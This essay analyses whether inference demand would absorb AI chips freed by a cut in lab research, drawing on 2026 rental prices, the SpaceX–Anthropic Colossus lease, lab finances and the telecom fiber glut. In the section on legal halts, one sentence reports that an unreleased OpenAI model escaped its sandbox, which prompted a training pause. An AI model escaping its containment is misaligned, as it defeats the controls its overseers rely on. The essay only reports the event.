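On the other hand, the model assumes no unmet demand at the start, and the chip shortage may mean there is some. If customers already wanted a sixth more inference than they could get at the old price, they would use all the freed chips in the *r* = 0.25 case immediately.

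### More tokens from the same chips

Gains in serving efficiency reduce *G*. If tokens served per unit of computing capacity grow by a factor *E* each year and token use grows by a factor *T*, then *G* = *T* / *E*. With *K* at 2.5, token use has to grow by a factor of more than 2.5 × *E* each year to clear the surplus.

Google's API traffic grew about 4.6-fold in a year. If efficiency rose by half over that time, *G* would be about 3.1. If efficiency doubled, *G* would be 2.3, and demand would never absorb the surplus at the old price. Even tenfold growth, Epoch AI's May estimate for token use, would not be enough if efficiency improved more than fourfold.

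Epoch AI has estimated that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. In the formula, the low end of that range would cancel almost all of the tenfold growth, leaving a *G* of 1.1, but this overstates the effect. The fall in cost includes cheaper hardware, which *K* already counts, and most customers moved to better models instead of staying at the same level of performance. Epoch AI held model size fixed when it compared demand with supply. It noted that efficiency can raise or lower demand for compute, because it makes a model of a given size more capable but also lets smaller models replace larger ones.

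### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out daily peaks in customers' use. Companies keep enough chips for the busiest hour, so inference absorbs more chips than average use would suggest, and the surplus appears to run out sooner. But even then, a developer who can tolerate interruptions could rent idle chips cheaply at night.

It also treats all chips as interchangeable. Epoch AI, for example, counts a seventh-generation TPU as about 2.3 H100s based on its arithmetic speed, regardless of memory. If agents were the only customers, the growth in capacity to run them, 4.6, would be a better value for *K*, and demand that tripled each year would never catch up. Older chips would probably still be in surplus well after the new ones were fully used.

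The model's most important assumption is that customers' demand keeps growing after the cut. A one-off 20 percent fall in inference demand at the time of the cut would lengthen absorption from seven weeks to about four months with no new chips, and from 1.4 years to about 2.7 with capacity growing 2.5-fold. If demand also grew more slowly afterwards, perhaps because less research led to fewer model improvements, absorption would take even longer. If demand kept shrinking, *G* would be below 1 and the surplus would grow even with no new chips.

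## What happened in 2026 when some developers had chips to spare?

No leading lab appears to have made a deep cut in research during 2026, so the model can't be checked against a real case. Two episodes come close. In May a developer rented out a whole data center it had built for training, and in November several companies were trying to offload chips while AI shares were falling.

### The Colossus lease

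The developer was xAI, which makes the Grok models and has been part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. In May it rented Anthropic its first large data center, Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, and part of its second, Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 equivalents and that the whole deal costs up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025.

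Accounts of the contract's length conflict. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), stated that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity came online, and that either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports the same terms. About a week later, Musk described the deal on X as a 180-day lease. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains most of the discrepancy: neither side could give notice before about August, so the earliest exit was in early November, some 180 days after the start. The contract would run for three years if neither side ended it, but it bound Anthropic for only six months, or at most $7.5 billion.

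Anthropic was short of chips for serving its users. It had started to count use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time more heavily against subscribers' limits (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the new capacity from SpaceX would go mainly to inference for Claude subscribers. It also quotes SpaceX describing the deal as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity in our infrastructure."

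Colossus 1 had spare capacity because it was hard to use for training alongside xAI's other sites, not because xAI was training less. xAI was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, and Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reports that it had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other sites. 凤凰网's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of the same Bloomberg story, gives the details. SpaceX wanted to train its most advanced models across three sites, but Colossus 1 was more than ten miles from the other two and had an ageing network. It also contained several generations of Nvidia chips, and the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones during a training run. SpaceX decided that renting Colossus 1 out was worth more than fixing it. The company's own list of risks includes a need for far more AI chips than it can get, according to Cape Fear Advisors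 in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*.

These problems matter little for inference, where a small group of chips can work without the rest. The lease is therefore good evidence that a training site can switch to serving users in a couple of months at most.

Epoch AI thought that Anthropic might be paying a large premium, but a rough calculation suggests a moderate one. *SpaceX*, by robonomics, quotes a revised prospectus that puts the deal at about 325,000 GPUs, which makes the fee about $5.27 per GPU-hour. Colossus 1 has a little over 220,000 GPUs, so about 105,000 are in Colossus 2, which has mostly Blackwell chips. At $2.50 an hour for each H100e in Colossus 1 and $5 for each Blackwell chip, roughly the market rates that spring, the capacity would have cost about $930 million a month, and Anthropic agreed to pay a third more. At $3 and $5.80, closer to summer rates, the premium is about 13 percent.

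Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter but did not name the supplier. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Anthropic, Amended* that SpaceX earned almost exactly that amount from its largest customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic.

So one developer's spare capacity went quickly to a rival, at a good price. But the deal came during a shortage, and Colossus 1 was only about 2 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, whereas halving research at the five largest labs would free about 12 percent. Anthropic was also spending more than half of its compute bill on research, so the new chips may have let it avoid moving others from research to serving customers. The lease therefore doesn't show how much of the spare capacity inference absorbed.

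The two companies later extended the deal, and by October it consisted of two agreements that would cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, with the earliest exits in early April and at the end of May 2027. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) gives a spending ceiling of $120.5 billion through 2029. When reports suggested that Anthropic might stop renting after the middle of 2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would be glad to have the capacity back but he expected the opposite. Google also signed a lease with SpaceX, but SpaceX apparently still had to install the hardware, so the lease is weak evidence about spare chips.

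### Rental prices through the year

Published rental prices measure different things. A listed rate is what a cloud company advertises for renting a chip immediately. A transaction price is what a customer paid, often after bargaining. A contract price covers a commitment of a year or more. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median listed rate of $3.53 an hour for the H100 in mid-October, 29 percent above the transaction price of $2.74. The transaction index gives more weight to large rentals, which probably get discounts.

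The table gives prices per chip-hour. All the August figures are listed rates.

| Chip | Early 2026 | August | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | just under $2 (January) | $3.38 | $2.74 (transactions, mid-October) |
| H200 | about $2.03 (early March) | $4.47 | $6.53 (market rate, late November) |
| B200 | $2.31 (early March) | $6.22 | $8.92 (early December) |
| B300 | | $7.98 | $10.85 (late November) |

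The H100's January rate comes from Digital Citizen, which also reports firmer prices for the older A100. Tunguz reports the March figures from Ornn, a company that publishes an index of completed rentals, and gives the B200's price and its margin over the H200. The August medians cover 69 providers and come from a blog post by Akash Network, a cloud vendor.

Rents for the same chips rose in 2026 after falling in 2024 and 2025, though a chip normally gets cheaper as better ones come out. In August the listed rate for the H200, which has more memory, was about a third higher than the H100's, and by late November it was more than twice the H100's last reading in the table. The sources and dates differ, so the exact ratio means little, but one would expect a growing premium for memory if agents with long sessions were driving demand. Cheaper uses support demand for the older chips. Ornn Data's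 *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) estimates that a company running an open-weight model on rented hardware pays $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if it keeps the chips fully busy.

The size of the price increase depends heavily on the index. Ornn's B200 price nearly quadrupled between early March and early December, but other data cited by Digital Citizen put the B200 at slightly below $5 in January, more than twice Ornn's figure for March. In the three months to early December, Ornn's B200 price rose by 40 percent, from $6.38 to $8.92, while SemiAnalysis' rose by 20 percent, from $5.52 to $6.62, according to Сизов (2026), *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. Part of the gap may come from the method. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, its index rejects implausibly large jumps and carries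 the last accepted price forward for a limited time when a source goes missing. These rules keep out errors but could also make the index slow to register a real collapse.

Tunguz found that the B200's rental price jumped around major model releases from September 2025 on. He gives the example of GPT-5.5, whose long context needed the memory of the Blackwell chips. If new models do raise rents, a cut in research would remove one cause of the high rents in 2026. But a few releases in a rising market are weak evidence that new models raise rents, and Demirer and colleagues rarely found similar jumps in token use.

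Prices for long contracts rose less than spot prices. According to Silicon Data figures in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, the B200's spot price was 28 percent higher in November than in May, while 12-month contracts were up 22 percent and 24-month contracts were up 14 percent. If the two contracts cost the same per hour in May, and the first year of the 24-month contract also rose 22 percent, then the second year rose only about 6 percent. Renters were therefore paying much more than in May for immediate capacity, but only a little more for capacity in 2028. In April, by contrast, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were paying more than the current rate to lock in future capacity.

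### The turn in November

The chip rental market softened in the last weeks of November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports several signs of this from a SemiAnalysis client note and Ornn's data. SpaceX cut its rate for small clusters of Blackwell chips from at least $15 an hour to $10–12, about what Anthropic and Google pay for large clusters. B300 rents were 24 percent below their mid-October peak, while H200 rents were 16 percent and B200 rents 9 percent below their early November peaks.

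Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 per chip-hour. This is the closest thing so far to a price for freed compute, although Anthropic may not have been cutting back, since it had planned to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. The offer was 23 percent below the market rate at the time, though part of the discount was presumably for the size of the cluster and the later delivery. Renting all 50,000 chips would cost about $180 million a month, compared with about $74 million at the March price of $2.03 per chip-hour.

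Some of the extra supply came from a new American rule that stops Chinese companies from using advanced chips through data centers in Southeast Asia. The head of General Compute, a small cloud company, told TechCrunch that perhaps 1 gigawatt of capacity would return to the market, which he thought was a lot but not enough to cause a glut. Judging by OpenAI's fleet, a gigawatt supports about 0.9 million H100 equivalents, which would be 2 to 3 percent of the world's running capacity if the total had grown 2.6-fold since the end of 2025.

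If that alone had caused the 9 percent fall in B200 rents, the price elasticity would be only 0.2 to 0.3, lower than the lowest case in the earlier calculations. But it was probably not the only cause, and much of the world's capacity is under long contracts or kept by its owners, so a gigawatt is a much larger share of the short-term market than of the total. I would not use this elasticity to predict the effect of a research cut, but it seems that a fairly small release of chips can move spot prices quickly.

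People in the market disagree about how serious the change is. Ornn's head of markets called it a one-time dip after the rule took effect, and Silicon Data's head of research saw no sign of an effect on demand. Both companies sell price data, and Silicon Data has a sister company that brokers compute, so neither would gain from a collapse. The B300's decline had also begun in mid-October, apparently before the rule. Two articles in The Information describe a more serious change. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply," and *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports brokers' accounts of AI startups that had committed to more servers than they could use. Those startups are a closer match for a research cut than xAI was, because they had chips left over and no better site to move to. It is unknown how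 many chips they have or what they get for them.

GPU rental prices also moved in no clear direction in the week to November 28, as H100, H200 and B200 prices rose while B300 prices fell (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

### Chips without power

Chips can sit idle even when demand is strong. At the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold at least 4 million H100e that nobody was running yet. Some were in transit or being installed, and others were presumably waiting for a building or an electricity connection. Epoch AI's estimate doesn't separate the two groups.

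A chip without power cannot serve customers or train models, so it does not lower the rental price. The lack of power is also one reason capacity that was already running, like Colossus 1, was worth a premium. Once the chip has power, it competes with all the others, whether or not demand has kept up. Unsold servers are different because their sellers have the hardware ready but lack buyers at the asking price.

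### Falling shares and high rents

Investors were much more pessimistic than renters. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. On November 24, the day SemiAnalysis sent its note about cooling rents, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 6 percent and those of the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius fell 11 percent, as Parekh recounts. The B200 still rented for far more than it had in the summer.

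A company's share price depends on what investors expect it to earn over many years, while a spot rent depends on how many chips are available today. Suppose a cloud company owns a chip that will last four years and costs $1 an hour to run. If investors expect it to rent for $9, $8, $7 and $6 an hour in successive years, the hourly margins add up to $26. If they then lower their forecast to $9, $6, $4 and $3, the total falls 31 percent to $18, even though today's rent hasn't changed. If the company owes lenders $16, the amount left for shareholders falls from $10 to $2. Rental companies with large debts can therefore lose most of their value well before rents fall.

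On this reading, share prices reflected an expected future surplus while rents reflected a current shortage, so both could be right. The weak rise in two-year contracts fits this, as does JPMorgan's June estimate, quoted by Parekh, that AI chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

Shares may also have fallen because borrowing became harder, which could hold rents up. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* that CoreWeave pays 7 percent on most of its debt, but that buyers of its ordinary bonds now want returns of 15 to 16 percent. Musk, whose company SpaceX would gain if smaller rivals failed, wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies that depend on AI data centers. Some of the capacity Anthropic has ordered for later years depends on its suppliers finding finance. If they can't, fewer chips will come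 online, and the owners of running chips will be able to charge more for longer. In the model, expensive credit would lower *K*, the growth of capacity, and inference would absorb a research cut sooner, as long as customers' budgets did not shrink as well.

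## Would inference demand survive the crash that cuts training?

So far the absorption model has assumed that demand for inference keeps growing after labs cut research. But whatever led labs to make the cut might also drive away customers, or the investors who pay for some of their use. If research takes a quarter of the world's AI compute, halving it frees 12.5 percent of capacity. Inference uses the other three quarters, so a one-sixth drop in inference would idle just as many chips. If both happened, the remaining inference would have to grow by 40 percent to fill the gap, instead of 17 percent. At a price elasticity of 1, the price would fall by 29 percent instead of 14.

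### Five causes of a cut

The table shows the model's results for five possible causes. Research takes a quarter of compute, and labs halve that share in every row except the last, where it stays the same. The other inputs are guesses meant to show how the causes differ. New chips are given as a percentage of capacity at the time of the cut, and the figure for the year before was 60 percent.

| Cause | Inference demand lost at once | Yearly growth afterwards | New chips per year | Time to fill the gap |
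|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger training runs stop paying off | none | 2 times | 60% | 11 months |
| Lenders and investors withdraw | one sixth | 2 times | 30% | 10 months |
| Customers find AI not worth its price | 30% | 1.5 times | 30% | 3 years |
| A court or a law halts frontier training | none | 2 times | 60% | 11 months |
| Chips arrive faster than paying demand | none | 2 times | capacity grows 2.5 times a year | never |

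If labs find that bigger training runs no longer produce much better models, their customers have no reason to leave, and the labs have a strong reason to sell them the freed compute. Labs could also get some improvement by spending more compute on each answer, letting a model reason for longer or make several attempts.

Cutting training could slow the growth of inference demand, because new models bring in demand. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because its new model, Astra, had strained its system (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). The company had expanded its compute 9.5-fold since 2023 and still ran short. A lab with no better model to launch would see fewer such surges. Cheaper rivals would also catch up with the best models, and customers who switched to a smaller model of the same quality would need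 fewer chips.

If lenders and investors withdraw, the supply of new chips falls along with demand. In August 2026, CoreWeave reported quarterly revenue of $2.6 billion and capital expenditure of $9.4 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Did Nvidia's Jensen Huang just make the AI buildout too big* (2026). CoreWeave raised about $18 billion in the same quarter. Without that money it could not have bought most of its new chips, though the ones it already had would have kept running. Because fewer new chips arrive, the gap in the table closes in 10 months even though a sixth of demand disappears. But orders take time to stop, and if chips kept arriving at the old pace, the gap would take a year and a half to close.

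Inference demand is least likely to absorb the freed compute if the crash starts with customers deciding that AI is not worth its price, because inference then falls first and labs cut research as their revenue shrinks. The companies that balked at their bills in 2026 were still buying AI, so a price cut might keep them, but a discount would not bring back a company that had found no use for agents.

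A legal halt to training would leave customers and existing models in place. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny found no ruling as of November 13.

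The plaintiffs also claim that deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks is unlawful. A judge who agreed might restrict models already in service, which would cut inference along with training.

*Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reported in September that Florida's attorney general had asked for a similar order against OpenAI alone. OpenAI had by then paused some training on its own. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where OpenAI was running it. *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (Downing, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had paused training of its most capable models the week before Florida's request. Bot Mutiny,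 citing Reuters, says the pause came after the request and that OpenAI will not resume until it has more safeguards.

OpenAI began turning away subscribers for lack of capacity less than four weeks after the August pause, so the pause did not leave it with spare chips. The pause probably freed few chips, because final training runs accounted for only about 7 percent of OpenAI's cloud bill in 2024 and safety research uses chips too.

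Labs might also agree to slow down together. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that at a staff meeting Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with rival labs. Such an agreement carries legal risk, since a separate lawsuit accuses four AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow development.

The last cause, chips arriving faster than paying demand, does not require a cut in training. Rents fall because cloud companies have built too much, and labs that still have money would probably use the cheap chips to do more research. SiliconANGLE suggests watching rents and use together. If rents fall while chips stay busy, cheaper compute may just be attracting new customers, but if use falls too, supply is growing faster than profitable demand. Training cuts could come later, once lenders had lost money on data centers and stopped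 financing labs as well.

### Inference that investors pay for

Some of today's inference exists only because investors cover part of its cost. Many of OpenAI's users pay nothing. People on flat-rate subscriptions can use more compute than their fee covers. Startups use venture capital to buy tokens for apps that they sell for less than the tokens cost. If funding stopped, these startups would have to raise their prices or close, and labs would have to decide how many free users they could afford.

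Nobody publishes the share of inference that depends on investors. If it were a third of the world total and a crash eliminated half of that, total inference would fall by one sixth, the figure in the table.

Anthropic looks less exposed than OpenAI. About $13.1 billion of its $16.28 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. But some of those businesses are startups spending investors' money. Others include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in Anthropic and sell it compute, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

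Critics call such arrangements circular finance. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gives the example of Nvidia agreeing to invest $100 billion in OpenAI while OpenAI planned to buy more Nvidia chips. OpenAI can serve real users with those chips, but some of the purchases that look like independent demand would stop if the investment did.

Free use could still survive a crash as long as the lab stayed solvent. A lab that has to pay for its chips anyway loses very little by serving free users on idle ones, and it can show those users advertisements.

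### Can a lab fill its chips by cutting prices?

A lab that stops training keeps its gross margin on serving. Anthropic's cost of serving customers rose 135 percent in the year to the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, but was still about 15 percent of revenue. The company could therefore cut its prices substantially before it lost money on each request.

Suppose again that research takes 60 percent of Anthropic's compute and serving 30 percent, so that halving research frees enough chips to double serving. The table shows the price cut needed to double use at different elasticities, and the effect on Anthropic's finances over six months. It assumes the compute bill stays at $8.9 billion because Anthropic has already committed to it.

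| Price elasticity | Price cut | Revenue | Left after the compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before the cut) | none | $16.3 billion | $7.4 billion |
| 2 | 29% | $23.0 billion | $14.1 billion |
| 1.11 | 46% | $17.4 billion | $8.5 billion |
| 0.55 | 72% | $9.2 billion | $0.3 billion |

Even in the last row, Anthropic would charge almost twice what it costs to serve each request. It could fill the chips, but it would have almost nothing left for salaries and other expenses. In the other rows it would end up with more money than before.

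Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 1.11 includes customers won from rivals, so a lab that cut prices alone might see a similar response. If every lab had chips to fill and cut prices at once, none could win many customers from the others, and the last row would be a better guide.

Britain's Penny Post reform of 1840 cut the price of a whole service, replacing high charges based on distance with a low uniform rate. Odlyzko, in *Crisis and Mythology in the Telecom World*, reports that letters rose from 75.9 million in 1839 to 168.8 million in 1840, while revenue fell from £2.4 million to £1.4 million and profit from £1.6 million to £0.5 million. Revenue per letter dropped by about 74 percent, so the elasticity in the first year was roughly 0.6. In 1851 the post carried 361 million letters and revenue was back at £2.4 million.

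A lab with large compute bills may not be able to wait a decade for its revenue to recover, as a state-backed postal service could.

### Who has to pay for the chips?

Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $475 billion on compute from cloud companies, and up to $750 billion with chip leases. Forlini counts differently and gets $542 billion to $567 billion, of which $417 billion is for deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and last between one and 20 years. Fortune reported that Anthropic's future spending commitments total about $895 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure, according to a filing in early November. Anthropic's compute bill was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, spending even the $475 billion would take about 21 years.

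As of June 2026, Anthropic's customers had firmly committed to spending only about $10.8 billion, or 2 percent of the $475 billion. According to Kahn, many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering lower token prices to companies that sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend.

Much of what Anthropic owes is due whether or not it uses the chips. Lenders like these take-or-pay terms, and a data center's owner can borrow against a tenant's guaranteed payments. According to SiliconANGLE, lenders want to know who has to pay, for how long, whether the payment is due regardless of use, and whether the customer can cancel or renegotiate.

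Take-or-pay terms also reduce the chance of a sudden release of chips. If demand fell, a lab could not save money by returning them, so it would look for any way to earn some income from them, such as lowering prices, raising subscribers' quotas, selling overnight work at a discount, or renting them out if the contract allowed it. It might also continue its research, which would cost little extra. A lab in trouble would probably start by cutting staff and signing no new contracts, so the cut in training investment would reach the chip market years later, as old contracts ran out.

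Some leases can be ended on 90 days' notice, like the one Anthropic signed with SpaceX in May. Chips under such a lease could return to the market much sooner than chips under a long take-or-pay deal.

Bankruptcy would release the rest. Under American law, a bankrupt company can reject contracts it no longer wants, which leaves the supplier with a claim for damages alongside the other creditors. The cloud company would get its chips back and have to find other companies to rent them at once. The lab's customers would still want AI and mostly move to competitors, who would need chips to serve them. But the lab's research would end, and the chips used for it would have no obvious new user.

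This could free a very large amount of compute, because a few labs have signed most of the big contracts. OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over five years from 2027. Oracle is already spending heavily to build the capacity, and its free cash flow fell from about $26 billion in fiscal 2025 to minus $24 billion in fiscal 2026, according to SiliconANGLE. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would be left with expensive data centers and large debts, and would have a strong incentive to accept low rents.

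A cloud company could also fail. Its lenders would take the chips, which often serve as collateral, and sell them for whatever they could get. A buyer who paid a tenth of the original price could profit at rents too low to have kept the previous owner in business.

Nvidia is trying to make such failures less likely. In August it signed preliminary agreements with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI data centers, with an option for Nvidia to cover up to $125 billion of the risk. That would keep some projects going, but it would also increase the number of chips that eventually need paying customers. SiliconANGLE expects the plan to lower the risk of a crash in 2027 and 2028 and raise it in 2030.

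### The cases for and against a collapse

The writer Ed Zitron, one of the AI industry's best-known critics, argues that AI companies cannot cover their costs. *Depreciation* (2025), on DSHR's Blog, quotes his 2025 estimate that OpenAI spent $2.35 for every dollar it earned. On this view, people use so much AI because investors pay part of the bill, and when they stop, companies will have to raise prices and customers will leave.

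The Bulletin's December 2025 account adds evidence that customers get little for their money. It cites an MIT study in which 95 percent of companies got no return from their generative AI pilot projects. It also cites Bain's estimate that the industry needs $2 trillion of annual revenue to pay for its data centers and will probably fall $800 billion short. It says that after a crash, households may have to pay for power lines that nobody needs.

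Some of this is now out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $30 billion when the article appeared and $105 billion by August 2026. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was about twice its whole compute bill. OpenAI's gross margin of 33 percent in 2025 also suggests that its losses came mostly from research and other costs it could cut, not from serving customers. But $105 billion is only 5 percent of the $2 trillion, and fast revenue growth does not prove that customers earn enough from AI to keep paying.

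The optimists' best evidence is that customers compete for old chips as well as new ones. Nvidia argues that its systems keep their value because other customers can take them over and updates to CUDA, its programming software, make them faster. CoreWeave recently rented out A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, until 2029. Nebius said it could have sold all of its planned 2027 capacity by August 2026, and its latest capacity auction cleared 15 percent above its previous record price. The labs can also point to waiting customers and growing margins.

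Nvidia, CoreWeave and Nebius all gain if lenders believe this, and many of the companies that SiliconANGLE covers are its sponsors. More importantly, all of the evidence comes from a shortage, and SiliconANGLE itself notes that the value of old chips has not yet been through a surplus.

### What happened to the fiber?

The telecommunications industry had such a surplus around 2000. Companies laid far too much optical fiber and investors lost their money, but internet traffic kept growing.

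The industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, or growing 8- to 16-fold a year. This had been true in 1995 and 1996, but *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) showed that traffic only about doubled each year from 1997. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, had pointed this out during the boom.

Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* compares the growth of capacity and demand on the American long-distance network between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Companies laid enough cable to increase the length of fiber fivefold, and new equipment multiplied the capacity of each fiber by about 100 by sending many colors of light through it. Together these increased potential capacity about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

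His figures for 1997 show where the fourfold comes from. The internet used only 10 percent of long-distance bandwidth and was growing 100 percent a year. Private data lines used 45 percent and were growing 40 percent a year, and voice calls used the other 45 percent and were growing 10 percent. After four years, total demand relative to 1997 was

0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.6 + 1.7 + 0.7 = 4.0

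If the internet had grown eightfold a year, its term alone would have been 0.10 × 8⁴, or about 410. The builders' 500-fold expansion was therefore roughly right for the traffic they expected. Odlyzko blames two mistakes. He says the builders believed an impossible growth rate for the internet and applied it to the whole network. Treating the growth of coding agents as the growth of all inference, including the systems that rank social media posts, repeats the second mistake.

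Demand survived the telecom crash. Odlyzko estimates that American internet backbones carried 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month in December 2000 and 140,000 to 250,000 in December 2003, a roughly sevenfold increase. American telecom revenue was $293 billion in 2000 and $294 billion in 2002. Odlyzko explains in *What caused the telecom crash* that the crash hit the companies that made and laid the equipment, while the companies that sold services did reasonably well.

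Demand growth still wasn't enough to fill the fiber. Capacity had grown 125 times as much as demand, and demand that doubles every year needs about seven years to make up that difference. For this reason, Odlyzko expected the glut to last a long time (*Internet growth myths*). Laser Focus World, a trade magazine, quotes an estimate that traffic used only 5 to 15 percent of what the backbones could carry with all their equipment installed. One transatlantic cable that cost $850 million to build sold for $18 million.

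Other companies' mistakes could ruin even a company with a sound forecast. Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, assumed that traffic would double each year, as Odlyzko recalled on the mailing list of NANOG, a network operators' group. Competitors that expected much faster growth also built capacity, and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002.

The fiber boom also shows how people can misread a shortage. In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its crowded link to the United States. Its press release described brisk use of the new capacity as evidence of suppressed demand. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the traffic records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third, while working-day use of the link fell from nearly 60 percent of capacity to about 35 percent. There had been some unmet demand, but much less than the crowded link suggested. Labs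 that report a shortage of chips could also have less unmet demand than the shortage suggests.

AI companies have not overbuilt on anything like the scale that fiber companies did. If computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year and demand only doubled, capacity would outgrow demand about 2.4-fold over four years, compared with 125-fold for fiber. The gap could be wider for agents, because capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in the latest year. If that continued for four years while demand for agents doubled each year, capacity would outgrow demand 28-fold. Better chips and software can also raise the capacity of data centers, as new optical equipment did for fiber, which makes demand forecasts based on today's hardware unreliable.

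### How quickly chips lose their value

Fiber in the ground lasts for decades, so a buyer after the crash could wait for traffic to grow. Chips lose their value much sooner. If new chips give 30 percent more computing for the money each year, a chip left idle for three years returns to a market where the same money buys 2.2 times as much compute. (Fiber can become outdated too, and Odlyzko's impression is that much of what companies laid around 2000 was never used because better fiber replaced it.)

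How soon a chip becomes worthless is disputed. According to DSHR's Blog, the largest technology companies spread the cost of their servers over five to six years in their accounts. The investor Jim Chanos, who bets on falling share prices, has suggested that Meta's AI chips might last only two to three years. If so, the companies have overstated their profits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2025 that once Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away."

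Huang has not been proved right so far. H100s, which belong to the Hopper generation, rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026. Scarcity has changed the economics of the newer chips even more. A B200 cost about $50,000 when it came out in late 2024. At the $2.80 an hour that some companies charged in 2025, it would have taken about two years of constant use to earn that back, before the cost of power. At the early December 2026 rate of $8.92, it would take less than eight months.

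In a glut, the rent on an old chip could fall a long way before its owner switched it off. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs around 11 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is 4 percent of the October rent, although staff and space add to the running cost. Owners would retire the chip sooner if they needed its power for newer ones. But they might have power to spare in a glut, and then old chips would stay on the market at very low rents.

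The mainframe computers of the 1980s may be a closer precedent than fiber. Companies leased them out and counted on their resale value. According to SiliconANGLE, that value collapsed after Congress ended an investment tax credit in 1986, just as cheaper microprocessor-based computers were arriving. AI lenders are exposed to the same combination of tighter finance and better machines. DSHR's Blog gives the example of a borrower who defaults a year after buying its chips. A lender that assumed a five-year life would still value them at 80 percent of the purchase price, while a buyer who knew the next generation was months away might offer 20 percent.

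## If inference takes up the chips, is there no overhang?

If inference customers take up the freed chips at close to the old price, developers will have no cheap chips to train on. Absorption therefore mostly rules out an overhang of cheap compute. But people worry about an overhang because it could let AI capabilities jump suddenly, and labs could make such a jump without cheap chips.

### Outbidding paying users

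Once a company has rented a chip to serve users, a developer who wants to train on it has to offer the owner more than that company pays. A lab that takes chips away from serving its own customers gives up the revenue those chips were earning. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned more than $5 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute to serve customers. While a lab has customers waiting, it needs to expect a very high return from research to justify moving chips there.

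An owner who has divided a cluster of 10,000 chips among 50 inference customers can't offer the whole cluster for one training run until all 50 have left.

Any discount that remains also shrinks as developers rent more of the freed compute for training. In the earlier model, halving research lowers rents by about 14 percent at a price elasticity of 1, but developers get that full discount only if they rent back a small number of chips. If they rented back half of the freed compute, inference would have less to absorb and the discount would be 8 percent. If they rented back all of it, the discount would disappear.

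### How much is a 14 percent discount worth?

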